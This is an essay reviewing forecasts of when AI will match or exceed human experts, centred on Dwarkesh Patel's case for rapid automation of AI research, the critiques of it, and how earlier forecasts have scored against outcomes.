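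In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. In odds, Erdil's estimate is one to four and Kokotajlo's is more than one to one. Modest disagreements about two or three pieces of evidence could produce that gap.

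Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself with a fixed stock of computers and real-world data. Kokotajlo expects that once AI fully automates AI research, weaknesses such as needing enormous amounts of data will disappear fairly quickly. Erdil thinks the existing evidence doesn't justify much confidence that self-improvement would continue through many orders of magnitude. Kokotajlo's argument depends very little on the wider economy, so evidence about adoption in ordinary firms hardly affects it.

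| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | AGI under the site's criteria | About 2033 (early 2026) | Combined individual judgements |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | METR's report, Anthropic's figures, their own model |
| Kokotajlo | AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | AI research close to full automation, then a feedback loop |
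| Erdil | AI better than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 | Too little evidence for a long feedback loop |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 (median) | The same doubt about the loop |

Some forecasts that sound bolder are hard to place in this table. Shane Legg gives at least even odds of minimal AGI by 2028, but minimal AGI is a much lower bar than beating every expert. At the other extreme, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

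### Patel's change of mind

Dwarkesh Patel used to be one of the best-known people arguing that AGI was further off than AI companies claimed. Patel (2025) called continual learning a huge bottleneck in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, and show notes from the Limitless Podcast give Patel's estimate as a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. In November 2026, Patel (2026) gave a much earlier forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

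The argument begins with evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research, including METR's report. Patel also notes that the top 10% of AI users among OpenAI's researchers increased their agent use from about \$1,000 a day to over \$7,000 during the summer. That figure measures how much AI the researchers used, so it is weaker evidence of progress than METR's report.

Patel then extrapolates from mathematics to AI research. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by the autumn of 2026 they had solved a Millennium Prize problem. Patel thinks AI research resembles the parts of mathematics where models did best, because it rewards persistence and combining known ideas, and because researchers can measure whether a change makes training more efficient. As an example, Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's view that people could have invented the transformer, the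 network design behind today's language models, two years earlier.

Toby Ord had objected that proof is only part of mathematics, and that there was little evidence AI could ask powerful questions or open new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. Patel adds that a new theory may matter more in mathematics than a long list of settled conjectures, but that an AI company mainly wants methods that work and can do without the theory. This is a good answer to the charge that AI lacks the taste of a great mathematician, but a weaker one to the worry that AI research requires judgement about which experiment to run, since testing one idea about training may take a large share of a company's computers.

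The last step is from AI research to everything else. Patel expects automated research to produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. The automated researchers would build later models that are good at other tasks, such as law or teaching. This differs from the usual extrapolation across tasks because Patel doesn't claim that a model's skill in mathematics will make that same model good at them.

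Patel's forecast still depends on all three extrapolations. Patel extrapolates across time by expecting recent progress to continue and speed up. Going from mathematics to AI research is an extrapolation across tasks, though a smaller one than going from mathematics to all human work. Skill on well-specified research problems also has to carry over to a company's actual research. Most of the obstacles to adoption elsewhere don't apply here, because the company using the AI also makes it.

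Several critics disputed these steps. One reader, who used AI all day at work, saw nothing like what Patel described. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) accepts that models are still worse than people at almost everything, and says GPT-6 "can't be my video editor". Since the forecast depends on how well models do AI research, poor results in other jobs are only weak evidence against it. Another critic, Cindy Wu, disputed the link to mathematics, arguing that much of the work of making AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game. Patel answers that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game.

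Wu also doubted that AI could supply the data needed for such progress. Patel cites a study with a Princeton student, Jerry Han, which compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement in pre-training than better designs did. Patel says most of the gain in data came from filtering it and generating synthetic text, which machine learning researchers can do without expertise in other subjects. That supports the claim that AI could supply the data for pre-training, but it doesn't show where the data for training AI to judge as a lawyer or teacher would come from.

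Critics had questioned the last step of Patel's argument before the essay appeared. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, agrees that models will be superhuman engineers of large computer systems within a few years. He expects this to make experiments much easier, but he doesn't expect the resulting models to be dramatically different in nature. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, objects to projecting the mathematical trend forward, arguing that the more one knows, the harder it is to learn more.

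Patel's comparison with the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 is also weak because, despite that enormous progress, models still don't keep learning on the job as a person does, which was Patel's own objection in 2025. Repeating that much progress in one year would close this gap only if researchers discovered something they hadn't found before. They might, since AI researchers could try far more ideas. But the mathematical results provide little evidence about whether this particular problem will be solved, and Patel's date for AI matching experts in every field depends on solving it.

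In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Dan Williams (2026) separates forecasts of imminent superintelligence into a claim about the direction of AI and claims about speed and scale. The evidence Patel cites strongly supports expecting AI to take over more of AI research, but it is much weaker support for a 2030 timeline.

### Forecasts that have come due

Forecasters can already score some predictions of intermediate steps toward AGI, but not yet predictions of AGI itself. Cotra's January 2026 forecast of METR's longest time horizon, which Cotra withdrew in March, is especially useful because it gave a range as well as a median. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised this to 24 in case the faster recent pace was real.

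Cotra's median forecast implied that time horizons would double roughly every five months, but they have recently doubled in less than four. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours equals Cotra's 80th percentile. Results should reach or exceed the 80th percentile one time in five, so the median was too low but the range may have been reasonable. The replacement guess of over 100 hours may be too high. At METR's recent pace, a model would reach 100 hours about five months after Astra, in early 2027.

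Forecasts about mathematics and research were also too low. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in 2025 on whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance, and another quarter gave only 30%. AI solved one in 2026. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens. The first group's penalty is $(1-0.81)^2 \approx 0.04$ and the second's is $(1-0.30)^2 = 0.49$, though one question isn't enough to tell which group forecasts better in general. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's central estimate for the overall change in pace at Anthropic was a factor of 2.

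Other forecasts predicted faster change than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65% of their own scenario's pace, an estimate they later revised to 75%. In the scenario, China also merges its AI projects by mid-2026, but the AI Futures Project saw no sign that this had happened. Companies make such errors too. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's revenue was \$20 billion below earlier projections.

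The AI Futures Project has erred in both directions on how much AI speeds up AI research. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because the group had come to expect less help from AI before that point. By April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group judged that AI's contribution to research was much further behind the *AI 2027* scenario than most other measures were. In November, using METR's figures, it judged the resulting acceleration to be five months ahead of the scenario. Some of that change may be real progress, but such a large swing in three months shows that nobody outside the companies can measure AI's contribution well, and the earliest forecast dates now depend on it.

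More forecasts can be checked at the end of 2027. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated by then. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games store, and robots that fold laundry at about human speed. If AI research is not fully automated by then, a forecaster who gave it a 55% chance will have assigned 45% to the actual outcome, and one who gave it 10% will have assigned 90%. The result would favour the second forecaster by a factor of only two.
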